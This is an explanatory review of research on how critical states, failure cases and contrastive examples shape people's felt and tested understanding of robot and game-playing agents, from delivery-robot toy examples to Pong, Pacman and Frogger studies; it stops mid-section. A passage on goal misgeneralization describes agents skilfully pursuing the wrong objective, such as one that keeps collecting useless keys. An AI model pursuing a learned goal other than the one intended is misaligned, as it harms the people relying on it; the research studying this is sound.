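# How critical states, failure cases and contrastive examples affect felt and measured understanding of robots

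## What does it mean to understand a robot, and why measure the feeling separately?

Human-robot interaction is the study of how people predict, supervise and work alongside robots. A person who watches a robot forms a mental model of it, which is a working idea of what the robot is trying to do, what it can do and what it will do next. In *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning*, Booth, Sharma and colleagues note that people form these models just by watching, consciously or not, and that the models vary in quality. Errors in the model cause problems. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) describe users who trust a robot too little and interfere unnecessarily, and users who trust it too much and expect it to handle situations it cannot.

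People often feel that they understand a robot better than they do. Watching the robot in ordinary operation corrects this slowly, because at most moments the outcome is much the same whichever action it takes. Researchers have therefore looked for more informative examples: moments where the choice of action matters most, cases where the robot fails or struggles, and near misses or contrasts that show where its behaviour changes. Such examples may make people less confident in their understanding but more often right, so researchers need to measure felt understanding and accuracy separately.

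### A delivery robot and a patch of mud

Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work with a delivery robot that carries a package across ground with mud on it. At each moment the robot is in some *state*, which includes its own square and the position of the mud, and it takes an *action*, such as a move to a neighbouring square. A *reward function* scores every move. Here each step costs 1 point and each muddy square costs a further 3. (Recharging the battery earns 3.5, which can stay out of the picture.) The rewards along a route add up to the *return*. In the general formula a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks the rewards that come later:

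return = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ set to 1, the return is a plain sum.

Suppose the robot stands in front of a muddy square, four steps from the door. The straight route takes four steps and crosses the mud once, for a return of −7. Going round adds two steps but avoids the mud, for a return of −6, so the robot goes round. In a second yard, the mud spreads further to both sides. Going round now adds four steps, for a return of −8, while the straight route still crosses one muddy square and returns −7, so the robot drives through.

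A robot's *policy* is the rule that picks its action in each state. The *action value*, written Q(s, a), is the return the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. In the first yard, Q is −7 for driving ahead and −6 for turning aside, so the wrong choice would lower the expected return by one point. The size of this difference matters, as well as which action is better. A computer can calculate the action values exactly for a yard this small. A neural network that has learned to drive a car gives only estimates, which may be wrong. Huang and colleagues also point out that nobody can examine what it would do in every possible state.

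A viewer sees the two trips but none of the numbers. The viewer can infer from the first trip that a muddy square loses the robot at least as many points as two steps, and from the second that it loses no more than four steps would. Reasoning backwards from behaviour to the reward function in this way is called inverse reinforcement learning, and Lee and colleagues use it as a model of how people learn from demonstrations. In a third yard, the robot must choose between two muddy squares in a row and a detour of four extra steps. A viewer who has concluded that the robot refuses long detours will predict that it drives through the mud, but one who has grasped the trade-off will work out that two muddy squares lose at least as many points as four steps, and will correctly predict the detour. The mud would lose the robot 6 points and the extra steps 4. The two viewers may have felt equally sure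 after the second trip.

### Asking people and testing them

Felt understanding is how well people say they understand a robot. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) proposed a questionnaire that later studies still adapt. They define explanation satisfaction as how far users feel they understand a system, and ask people to rate whether an explanation is satisfying, seems complete and has enough detail. Other researchers ask people how confident they are in each answer, or how much mental effort the task took. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked novices whether they had enough information to assess a robot's ability to do a household task.

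Measured understanding comes from testing people on cases they have not seen. In the simplest version, they predict the robot's next action or route, as in the third yard above. They may instead predict whether it will succeed. In a different test, people judge which of two agents is better. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), participants corrected a game-playing agent, compared its old and new policies side by side, and kept the one they judged better. Later, when their bonus depended on the next game, they chose whether to play it themselves or let the agent play. Huang and colleagues asked people to act as supervisors and decide in each situation whether they would take control.

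These tests require different knowledge. Someone can predict the delivery robot's route without knowing that its wheels slip on wet grass. Choosing between two robots requires only a ranking, which may be correct even when every detailed prediction is wrong. To take over at the right times, a person must know where the robot goes wrong and whether they would do better. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, list further trade-offs. Next-action questions are easy to mark, but people can sometimes guess the answer, and a single action reveals little about a task that takes hundreds of them. Questions about the agent's overall goal cover longer-term behaviour, but the researcher must first train several agents with different reward functions.

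Whether a study finds that people understand a system can depend on how it tests them. In an experiment by Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, 200 people learned to predict how a simulated AI would classify wavy lines. Highlighting was meant to show them the relevant part of each line, but its correctness varied between groups. In the group with fully correct highlighting, 23 people predicted at least 80% of the test cases correctly. Only 12 of the 23 could name the pattern that the AI used; nine named a wrong one and two reported none. Some of those 11 may have learned a pattern that they could not put into words, so the result does not prove that they lacked understanding.

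The ratings in the same experiment correlated strongly with one another (.65 to .83) but only weakly with accuracy (.24 at most). When the highlighting was only 55% correct, people predicted little better than chance, yet 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI works. Ratings correlated more strongly with accuracy when the highlighting was fully correct (.28 to .43), so they can be informative, but they were least informative when people had the least information to base their predictions on.

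The same mismatch occurs with physical robots. In *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), people gave commands to a robot that scratched or bathed them. When a basic version ignored their commands, they noticed during scratching, which has an obvious target, but during bathing, where the right pressure is a matter of taste, they rated its success highly although its behaviour had not changed. People can also prefer a robot that is less clear. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) tested an assistive robot, varying how clearly its motion revealed the goal it had inferred from the user. Twenty participants identified that goal in 54% of trials with ordinary motion, 96% with moderately revealing motion and 99% with the most revealing motion. Some of them liked the middle setting best because the clearest robot seemed too assertive.

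Another weakness of ratings is that people's standards can change. In *Better Together?* (2024), most participants rated their understanding of an AI system the same before and after a set of explanations, yet said in conversation that it had improved. They had seen how much there was to know and had raised their standard for a good understanding. The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) reports that people consistently rate their understanding lower after being asked to apply it in practice, so a rating taken after a test is not equivalent to one taken before. It also reports that explanations exposing a system's inner workings raised tested understanding but had no significant effect on felt understanding. However, *Better Together?* and *Information That Matters* (2024) cite earlier work in which felt understanding fell.

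### Two early warnings

Hoffman and colleagues offered their questionnaire as one measure among several. They warned that people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex systems. They recommended collecting a confidence rating with every prediction and using more than one test, since success on one may not carry over to another. Their paper contains no experiment showing that satisfaction misleads. To check the scale, they had eight volunteers rate explanations. Good explanations averaged 42.75 points and bad ones 30.00, a large difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

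The experimental evidence came from *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020). Participants saw photographs of meals and a simulated AI's judgement of whether the fat content exceeded a given level. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time. It explained its judgements either inductively, by showing four similar meals, or deductively, by listing the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people did a proxy task, an artificial stand-in for real use, in which they predicted what the AI would decide. Their accuracy was 64% with either form of explanation, and 62% of them preferred the inductive one. In the other experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves with the AI's advice. Of the 65 who saw explanations, 63% preferred the deductive form. But when the AI was wrong, people reached the right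 answer 63% of the time with inductive explanations and 48% with deductive ones.

So people's preference reversed between the tasks, and in the realistic one they favoured the explanation that left people worse at catching errors. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. A meal photograph is very different from a moving robot, but the warning applies directly because predicting a robot's next action is also a proxy task. Someone who predicts well when a researcher asks may not bother to predict while supervising a robot and doing other work.

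### Being sure and being right

Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. Suppose a viewer makes 20 predictions about the delivery robot, is 90% sure on average and gets 12 right, or 60%. This viewer is overconfident by 30 percentage points. After seeing some harder examples, the viewer is 70% sure and gets 75% right, and so is slightly underconfident. The hope is that examples will raise accuracy and bring confidence closer to it, as they did here, but several other outcomes are possible.

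| Viewer | Average confidence | Correct | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the harder examples | 90% | 60% | +30 |
| Less sure, more accurate | 70% | 75% | −5 |
| Less sure, no more accurate | 70% | 60% | +10 |
| Equally sure, more accurate | 90% | 75% | +15 |
| More sure, more accurate | 95% | 90% | +5 |
| Less sure, less accurate | 70% | 40% | +30 |

The viewer whose confidence drops to 70% while accuracy stays at 60% is much better calibrated but has learned nothing new about what the robot will do. The lower confidence may still be useful, since a doubtful supervisor watches more closely. The viewer whose confidence stays at 90% while accuracy rises to 75% has learned something about the robot. If a study reports only the gap between confidence and accuracy, readers cannot distinguish these outcomes.

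A supervisor needs to know *which* of their own answers are shaky to decide when to step in, and averages do not show whether people know this either. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025), 100 people saw explanations of agents playing the video game Ms. Pacman and picked each agent's goal from four options, so guessing would score 25%. The best of four explanation methods, a video of a similar moment from the agent's training, led to 53.0% correct answers; the others led to 34.9%, 28.7% and 22.5%. People rated 54% of the 1,600 answers "confident" or "very confident", and about 38% of those were correct, compared with 29% of the rest. Confidence was therefore slightly informative overall, but for one method, a plain description of the agent's next action, only 21% of the "very confident" answers were correct. Because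 the ratings were not percentages, data like these can show that confidence was misplaced, but not by how many percentage points.

### The kinds of example

A *critical state* is a situation in which the robot estimates that a few actions are much better than the rest. The muddy square is a poor candidate because its choices differ by only one point. A narrow path beside a ditch is a good one, since a single wrong step loses the package. But a robot that never learned about ditches will not identify the path as critical.

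A *failure case* is a real example of the robot performing badly. Sheidlower and colleagues gave participants short descriptions of real failures, such as a robot that grasped a can and then halted without putting it in the refrigerator. An *erroneous example* contains a mistake that the teacher invented. A teacher might show the delivery robot making a four-step detour around one muddy square, which it would never do, and ask the learner to find and correct the error. A learner who takes the invented mistake for a real one ends up with a worse mental model than before.

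The first two yards illustrate a *near miss* because they differ only in how far the mud spreads, yet the robot acts differently. They form a *contrastive example* when shown together so that people can learn from the difference. Booth and colleagues connect this to a theory from education research in which contrast means varying one aspect while holding the others constant. A *counterfactual* describes what would have happened under other conditions. For example, the robot would have gone round in both yards if the penalty for mud had been 5 points. One example can be of several kinds, so a failure beside the ditch would also be a critical state.

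Failures also differ in their cause. A robot may lack the ability to do the task, like a delivery robot that chooses to cross mud and gets stuck, or it may skilfully pursue the wrong objective, like one that drives neatly across a flower bed because its objective includes no penalty for crushing flowers. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes this distinction for agents in unfamiliar settings. A later paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), classes a failure as one of capability if the agent could not have done the intended task, whatever its goal. An agent can learn the wrong goal even from a correct reward function. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that had learned to open boxes with keys and went on skilfully collecting keys after most of them had stopped being useful.

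The two failures need different repairs. Better predictions of where wheels will sink would help the robot that got stuck, but would make the other robot more efficient at crossing flower beds. A viewer can't tell from a single clip of flattened flowers which robot flattened them, but might be able to after a second clip in which the robot passes up a clear path of the same length and again steers accurately over the flowers.

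## What do people learn from a robot's critical states?

Huang and colleagues proposed introducing people to a robot through its critical states. Someone about to ride in a self-driving car usually hears only a summary figure, such as a million miles without an accident, which doesn't show which situations the car still cannot handle. A passenger learns more from seeing what the car does when the vehicle in front brakes suddenly.

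### Finding the states that matter

Many learned policies do not fix a single action for each state. They give each action a probability, and the robot draws its action accordingly. The first definition of a critical state uses the *entropy* of these probabilities, a measure of how even they are:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. Entropy is zero when one action has all the probability and highest when every action is equally likely. With three actions, equal probabilities give an entropy of 1.10, while probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% give 0.11. A state is critical if its entropy is below a threshold t, which the researcher chooses.

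The second definition uses action values. A state is critical if the best value exceeds the average by more than a threshold:

maxₐ Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σₐ Q(s, a) > t

|A| is the number of actions. The left-hand side is what the robot would expect to lose by picking its next action at random instead of taking the best one. Suppose the delivery robot is on open grass and estimates a return of 10 for going ahead, 9.8 for turning left and 9.7 for turning right. The average is 9.83, so the gap is about 0.17. On a narrow path between two ditches its estimates are 10, −40 and −45. The average is now −25 and the gap is 35. With a threshold of, say, 5, the path is critical and the grass is not.

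The entropy definition would not work for an ordinary policy. A robot that simply maximises its return goes ahead every time in both places, because 10 is the highest number in both lists. Its entropy is then zero everywhere, and every state looks critical. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning avoids this by adding a bonus for randomness to the reward at each step, so that training maximises the expected value of

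Σₜ γᵗ [R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) + αH(π(·|sₜ))]

where α sets how much randomness is worth compared with reward. The resulting policy acts randomly where that costs little and precisely where a mistake is expensive. If it chose each action with a probability proportional to e^Q, for example, the delivery robot would go ahead 39% of the time on the grass, left 32% and right 29%. Between the ditches it would practically always go ahead.

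Huang and colleagues trained their policies with Soft Actor-Critic, a maximum-entropy method that learns action values alongside the policy. They found the value definition more reliable in practice, because a policy can earn the entropy bonus by exploiting quirks of the simulator. For example, if the simulator caps the steering angle, all commands beyond the cap have the same effect. The policy can spread its probability over those commands and so have high entropy, even though it always turns as sharply as it can.

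### Ten states in place of a whole policy

Huang (2019), in *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, points out that a large neural network can represent almost any behaviour, so its action in one state doesn't determine its actions in others. Strictly, viewers would have to see every state to know the robot's policy. Huang gets around this by telling them that the robot has strong preferences only in the states they see and in similar ones. They can then infer that it has no strong preference elsewhere, which covers most of its behaviour.

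Her example is a grid in which a robot can move only up or right. One goal is worth 10 and another is worth 1. The only critical state is the square where moving right would put the better goal out of reach. A viewer would learn very little about the policy from a recording that left out this square.

In a realistic task, the most critical states are often near-copies, such as successive frames of the same narrow escape. For a driving policy, Huang and colleagues therefore recorded 10,000 timesteps, kept the most critical 10%, sorted these into ten clusters and showed the most critical state from each. They measured similarity by the output of the network's last hidden layer, the numbers it computes just before choosing an action. The clusters therefore reflect differences in how the network represents the scenes, and a person may group the same scenes differently and so generalize to the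 wrong cases.

Viewers compare the robot's critical states with the situations they consider critical themselves. Huang and colleagues assume that viewers know the task well. The robot's set may include a state that is not critical, as when a car brakes hard with plenty of space in front, or omit one that is, such as a red light. It may also include a critical state with the wrong action. Any of these might lead a viewer to reject the robot. Viewers who accept the robot and then supervise it should leave it alone in situations that do not matter and in critical ones they have seen it handle. They should take over in situations they consider critical if nothing similar appeared among the robot's critical states, which requires them to notice what was missing. For example, a passenger who has seen the car stop only for people on crosswalks should be ready to brake for people crossing elsewhere.

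### Spotting errors in Pong

Huang and colleagues first tested how people respond to each kind of error, using the video game Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. A player's move matters when the ball has almost arrived and hardly at all when it is travelling away. The researchers assembled five sets of critical states by hand, each with at most one error, and showed each set to a different group. One set was correct, and another lacked a state in which the paddle must move up at once to reach the ball. Two sets included a state that was not truly critical, one a milder case than the other, and the fifth showed the paddle making the wrong move. A sixth group saw no states and read only that the policy wins 95% of the time. There were 72 participants, about 12 per group.

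People who saw the wrong move trusted the policy less than those who saw the correct set, were less willing to deploy it and thought it needed more help (p < 0.0001 for each). They also took control significantly more often in two of the six test situations. One of these was only weakly critical, so part of their extra caution was unnecessary.

Neither the missing state nor the superfluous ones significantly lowered any of the three ratings. People in these groups tended to take control more often at the two truly critical moments, but the evidence was weak (p = 0.11). Huang and colleagues suggest that Pong is so simple that people gave the policy the benefit of the doubt. That may be right, but participants were also well placed to notice the gap. They had judged whether each test situation was critical before seeing the policy, so they had recently looked at the kind of situation that was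 missing. A passenger would have to think of the missing cases unprompted, which is harder.

Many people were uneasy even after seeing the correct set. Almost half of those who saw it took control at a critical moment, although they had just seen the policy handle a similar one.

### Telling two drivers apart

The main study used policies that a computer had learned. A simulated car, seen from above, had to pass slower traffic on a highway and could only steer. Policy A was trained for 10,000 iterations and policy B for 3,000. They crashed at similar rates, once per 700 timesteps for A and once per 640 for B, and some crashes were unavoidable because the car could not brake. But B failed in a few simple traffic situations that A had learned to handle. Two of B's critical states were also unreasonable, because no particular action was necessary in them.

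Sixty people saw both policies in one of three ways. One group saw ten critical states per policy, another saw randomly chosen states, and the third watched a one-minute rollout, a continuous recording of the policy at work. All participants then rated how likely they would be to take control in nine situations, seven of them critical.

Only people who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from B than from A (p = 0.001). An overall test confirmed that this difference depended on what people had seen (F(2,777) = 5.30, p = 0.005). Trust ratings showed a similar but less clear pattern (F(2,57) = 2.37, p = 0.1). People in the critical-states group also agreed significantly more with A than with B about which situations were crucial (F(1,19) = 7.92, p = 0.01).

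Across the seven critical situations, people who had seen the critical states of either policy also intervened less than those who had seen a rollout or random states, and the type of example had a significant effect (F(2,57) = 5.57, p = 0.006). So trust rose for both policies, while people became better at telling them apart.

This is mostly a gain for policy A, because needless interventions make poor use of a capable driver, but the benefit is less clear for B. B fails in at least two of the seven situations, and a supervisor who is slower to step in there is worse off. Huang and colleagues ran their tests on the seven situations together, so the results show that people ranked the two policies correctly, but not that they would have taken over at the right moments. The study also compared only one pair of policies.

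The researchers leave open what to do about a policy that performs well but whose critical states make no sense. They suspect people should distrust it, because it has probably failed to learn something basic and will go wrong in situations that were not in its training.

### HIGHLIGHTS and the best moments of Pacman

In the same year, Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed a similar method by analogy with the videos that sports scouts make of players. Their algorithm scores the importance of a state by the distance from the best action value to the worst:

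I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) used this score for a driving agent, but used the best value minus the second best for the game Pacman. The delivery robot's estimates for going ahead, left and right show that the three measures can disagree.

| Position | Action values | Best minus average | Best minus worst | Best minus second best |
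|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open grass | 10, 9.8, 9.7 | 0.17 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Ditches on both sides | 10, −40, −45 | 35 | 55 | 50 |
| Ditch on the right only | 10, 9.8, −45 | 18.4 | 55 | 0.2 |

With a ditch on one side, the robot has two good choices and one disastrous one. The HIGHLIGHTS score is as high here as on a path between two ditches, while the second-best measure is as low as on open grass. Amir and Amir warn that their HIGHLIGHTS score may mean little when there are many actions, because the worst one is something the agent would never consider. The Pacman agents that Septon and colleagues trained had the opposite complication, since several of their nine possible moves were redundant and always low in value. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the definition of a critical state varies across the eight works it covers, and some researchers instead pick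 the states that most affected the agent's training. Findings about one kind of critical state may therefore not hold for another.

HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent through 50 simulated games and keeps the five most important moments, replacing the least important of them whenever it finds a more important one. Each moment appears within a clip of 40 consecutive states, since a single frame shows little of what the agent is doing. The five clips can resemble one another, so Amir and Amir also built a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. It compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary and replaces that one only if the new state is more important. A less important moment of a different kind can then keep its place.

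They tested the summaries on three agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games of Ms. Pacman and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants watched summaries of two agents with the score hidden and chose which agent should play for them, earning a 10-cent bonus for each correct choice. In the first experiment, 40 people saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries, random clips and clips from the start of play. The odds of a correct choice were 12 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS than with the opening clips and 2.4 times higher than with random ones. The advantage over random clips was significant only for the pair trained for 400 and 2,000 games. The opening clips were most misleading for the pair that should have been easiest to tell apart, probably because the best agent took more risks early in the game.

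In the second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips more consistently, tripling the odds of a correct choice, and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV raised them fivefold. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did significantly better than HIGHLIGHTS only when people compared the two weakest agents, the hardest pair. People often explained their choice for that pair by citing a single clip in which a ghost caught the weaker agent. Amir and Amir caution that viewers may give such an event too much weight unless the summary also shows how often it happens.

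People's confidence did not closely match their accuracy in either experiment. In the first, people chose more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips on the middle pair, but were no more confident. On the other two pairs, they were not significantly more accurate with HIGHLIGHTS, but they were more confident with random clips on one pair and with HIGHLIGHTS on the other. In the second experiment, basic HIGHLIGHTS made people more accurate than random clips did, without changing their confidence. Compared with the basic version, the diverse version increased both confidence and accuracy on the hardest pair, but only confidence on the easiest. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers judge a short summary sufficient because they cannot know what it left out.

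HIGHLIGHTS can also produce similar summaries for two agents of very different ability. *I Don't Think So* (2021) notes that this happens when the agents act alike in the states that both rate as important, so it selects states where the agents disagree instead.

### Later tests

Newer studies have found smaller or less consistent benefits. Septon and colleagues asked people to work out an agent's priorities, such as whether it gave more weight to speed or to staying in the right-hand lane. They compared HIGHLIGHTS with randomly chosen clips of the agent's play, which mostly show common situations. HIGHLIGHTS led to more accurate answers in Pacman (159 participants) but not in highway driving (127 participants). The researchers suspect that their highway environment allows too few distinct behaviours for the choice of clip to matter. Huang and colleagues had found a benefit on a simulated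 highway, but their participants had to decide when to take over, which is a different skill from ranking an agent's priorities.

Some participants also saw bar charts that split each action value into its sources, such as speed and lane position. The charts raised accuracy in both environments, and among people who saw them, the choice of states made no significant difference overall. People with charts were no more confident or satisfied than people who watched HIGHLIGHTS videos. In Pacman, the charts led to significantly better answers than the videos did, but both groups gave average ratings of about 5.4, compared with 4.9 for people who saw only random clips.

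*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) found the opposite pattern, in which written summaries improved felt understanding compared with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos but brought no clear gain in measured understanding. A language model wrote the summaries from logs of 50 episodes in which an agent had to find a key and unlock a door. After watching two minutes of an agent's full episodes, 192 people rated both kinds of summary. About three-quarters preferred the text, which scored higher on every item, including clarity, completeness and understandability. Each person then matched summaries of only one kind to videos of the agents. Neither kind led to significantly more correct matches for any of the three agents. Readers of the text were, however, significantly more confident (p = 0.0008) about one agent, which could see only nearby squares.

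Examples can also be chosen for how well they predict an agent's actions, rather than for criticality. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, trained a simple model on each candidate summary and scored the summary by how well that model predicted the agent's actions in other episodes. Their simulated car drove well in three lanes, but in the leftmost lane it only accelerated or braked. People who saw a high-scoring summary were better at recognising when to take over than people who saw a low-scoring one (160 participants, p = 0.02). The comparison did not include a critical-state summary, so it does not show which method is better. In a pilot study, viewers paid so much attention to collisions that they neglected speed and lane changes, much as the Pacman viewers had focused on a single capture.

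The best set of states also depends on how the viewer reasons from them. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, found that people generalize from the states they have seen differently in different contexts, and that summaries can work better when they match how the viewer generalizes. Entropy and value gaps describe only the robot. As *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) argues, they don't account for what the viewer already believes, so a summary may use its few examples to show behavior the viewer would have predicted anyway.

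### A room the robot has never seen

A more serious limit appears when the robot meets situations not covered in its training. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, trained an agent to reach a goal in four connected, simulated rooms. During training, the agent always started in the top-left room, and it learned to do well from there. It usually failed when it started in a different room.

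Participants watched ten recordings of the agent. One group saw recordings chosen at random, and another saw those containing the ten states with the lowest entropy. Both groups' recordings began in the familiar room. For a third group, a separate program first walked the agent to a random square anywhere in the four rooms, and the agent's own policy then took over. The researchers call these squares counterfactual states, because they show what the agent would do if it were there. They are also exploratory states, since the agent would not normally visit many of them.

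In the first task, people saw the agent in the unfamiliar room and chose which of three videos showed what it did next. In the second, they predicted whether it would succeed from various starting points.

| Recordings | Chose the right video | People | Predicted success or failure correctly | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4% | 10 | 63% | 19 |
| Critical states | 15% | 10 | 64% | 17 |
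| Exploratory states | 36% | 10 | 69% | 21 |

Guessing would have scored 33% on the first task. People who saw random recordings scored far lower, so they had formed a wrong expectation about the new room. One of the two wrong videos showed an agent that succeeds, and the researchers noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. Ten recordings of competent behaviour would encourage that assumption. Critical states hardly corrected it, because none of the critical-state recordings showed the agent in the new room either.

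People who saw the exploratory recordings did significantly better than both other groups, but their score of 36% was barely above chance. The recordings seem to have removed a false impression without giving people an accurate one. Each group had ten people, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. On the second task, the three groups did not differ significantly. Each of the two agents in that task could succeed from only one of the four rooms, so if the questions covered the rooms evenly, someone who always answered "fail" would have scored 75%, higher than any group.

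Exploration was also easier than it would be for a real robot. The researchers wrote the exploration program by hand for a small map, and it could take the agent to any square. Exploration would not help with a place the robot cannot reach during training, or with a change that affects every move, such as a floor that has become slippery all over.

Watkins, Huang and colleagues (2021) brought the two lines of work together in *Explaining robot policies*. They recommend critical states when the robot may encounter a great many situations, and exploratory states when it will work in places that differ from those where it trained. But a buyer may not know which case applies, because often nobody has anticipated how use will differ from training.

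A set of critical states can omit unfamiliar situations for two reasons. First, the algorithm selects from a record of what the robot has done. If the delivery robot trained in yards without ditches, the record contains no ditch to select. Exploration can fix this by taking the robot to a ditch. Second, the algorithm ranks states using the robot's own estimates. Standing beside its first ditch, the robot may still estimate 10, 9.8 and 9.7 for its three moves, as it would on open grass. The gap between the best estimate and the average is only 0.17, so the algorithm discards the most dangerous moment of the day as unimportant. More exploration fixes this only if the robot also learns from what happens next. A viewer could still infer the danger from the absence of ditches among the critical states, but people in the Pong study largely failed to make that kind of inference.

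Poorly trained robots are likely to have the least accurate value estimates, and they are also the robots whose flaws people most need to notice. Amir and Amir raise this possibility to explain why viewers clearly preferred HIGHLIGHTS summaries only for their best agent. They propose combining the importance scores of several agents, so that scores from a robot that has fallen into ditches can mark ditches as important for one that has not. Another remedy is to rank moments by how badly they turned out, as summaries of an agent's worst moments do, because a robot in a ditch has failed its delivery whatever value it assigned to its last step.

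## What do people learn from seeing a robot fail or struggle?

Watching a robot fail or struggle can correct a viewer's expectation that it will succeed everywhere. But a capable robot may run for days without failing, and its failures may all have the same cause. Researchers therefore look for informative failures in records of past behaviour, computer-generated situations and simulated environments.

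### Finding moments of weakness

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, search the record. Their program counts how often an agent visited each state, what it did there and which states followed. It also uses the agent's own estimate of each state's value, V(s), which is the highest action value available there. A *minimum* is a state that no recorded next state falls below:

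V(s) ≤ V(s′) for every state s′ that has followed s

A *maximum* is the reverse. The program also finds *uncertain* states, where the agent has spread its choices over many actions. It measures the spread by dividing the entropy by its highest possible value:

ξ(s) = −Σₐ p(a|s) ln p(a|s) / ln N

Here p(a|s) is the share of visits to state s on which the agent took action a, and N is the number of actions. An agent that chose its four actions on 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of visits would score 0.92 out of 1. The counts include visits during training, so the measure also picks out situations that were hard to learn. But a high score does not always mean difficulty, since the delivery robot would also score highly on open grass, where its direction hardly matters.

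A record contains only situations that have already happened, but *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal, 2019) describes a way to generate new ones. The researchers train a neural network on 10,000 frames of an agent's play to produce similar images from a short list of numbers. A search program then adjusts the numbers to meet a target, such as making the agent's best action value as low as possible.

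The researchers tried this on Seaquest, a game in which a submarine must surface for oxygen. For each action, they generated situations in which the agent valued that action highly. Many of the images showed the oxygen running out, regardless of the action, although only moving up makes sense then. The agent had apparently not learned to resurface, and further games confirmed that it died mostly by suffocation. They also trained a simulated car among pedestrians who crossed only when it was safe. The situations that the car rated worst included traffic lights and other cars, but no imminent collision with a person. When the researchers added pedestrians who stared at their phones, the car ran them over.

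The second discovery required noticing what was missing from the images, which most people in the Pong study failed to do. Rupprecht and colleagues had designed the traffic and knew what to look for, but they did not test whether other viewers would notice.

A search for the worst situations can also turn up ones that hardly ever occur. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020), in *RoCUS*, imagine a self-driving car that swerves most violently when it meets a farm animal at 60 miles an hour. People in New York City would learn more from seeing it swerve, less sharply, when a pedestrian steps towards it. Their program draws examples with a probability proportional to

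p(b̂ = b* | t, τ) × p(τ | t) × π(t)

where π(t) is how likely environment t is in real use and p(τ | t) is how likely the robot is to follow path τ there. The first term is high when the path shows the behaviour of interest, b*, such as a long delay.

Suppose the delivery robot meets dry grass in 90% of yards, wet grass in 9% and ice in 1%. Its delays are negligible on dry grass, moderate on wet grass and severe on ice, so the first term is 0.01 for dry grass, 0.5 for wet grass and 1 for ice. If the robot's path in each yard is fixed, multiplying these values by how often each surface occurs gives 0.009, 0.045 and 0.010, so about 70% of the examples will show wet grass. If only the longest delays were chosen, all the examples would show ice.

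Zhou and colleagues used the method to repair a tabletop robot arm that often failed to reach targets under a T-shaped divider, on either side of it. They sampled the arm's most successful attempts and found that all the targets were on the left. This suggested that the arm was catching on the divider when it reached to the right. They made it keep further away from the divider, and it performed much better on the right. The researchers found this weakness by looking at successes rather than failures, but they were debugging their own controller and ran no study with other viewers.

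Newer work searches for failures in physical tasks. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) finds small changes to an object's shape that make a robot fail to handle it. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) edits the robot's camera images, for instance by adding a trash can, to predict without running the robot which conditions will impair its performance.

### Three players of Frogger

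Sequeira and Gervasio used the video game Frogger to study how viewers interpret such moments. The player moves frogs one at a time across a road, a strip of grass and a river with floating logs to reach the lilypads on the far side. Once two frogs arrive, the next level begins with faster cars and logs. The player has three lives and loses one whenever a car hits the frog, the frog ends up in the river or off the screen, or the player fails to complete the level within 100 moves.

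The researchers trained three agents and recorded 2,000 test games for each.

| Agent | Average level | Lives lost in the river | Lives lost to cars | Lives lost to the move limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| High-vision | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
| Fear-water | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

The high-vision agent detects cars from so far away that it crosses the road too cautiously and runs out of moves. The fear-water agent has a badly designed objective. It loses 10,000 points for dying in the river, twice what it would earn by reaching a lilypad, so it never leaves the bank.

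Eleven kinds of summary showed the agents playing, with the score hidden. Six contained four clips of a single kind: maxima, minima, certain moments, uncertain moments, frequent states or infrequent states. Three combined two clips from each end of a scale, such as two maxima and two minima. One contained a clip of each of the six kinds. Each clip in these ten summaries lasted about five seconds. The last summary was one longer sequence that began at a minimum and ended at a maximum.

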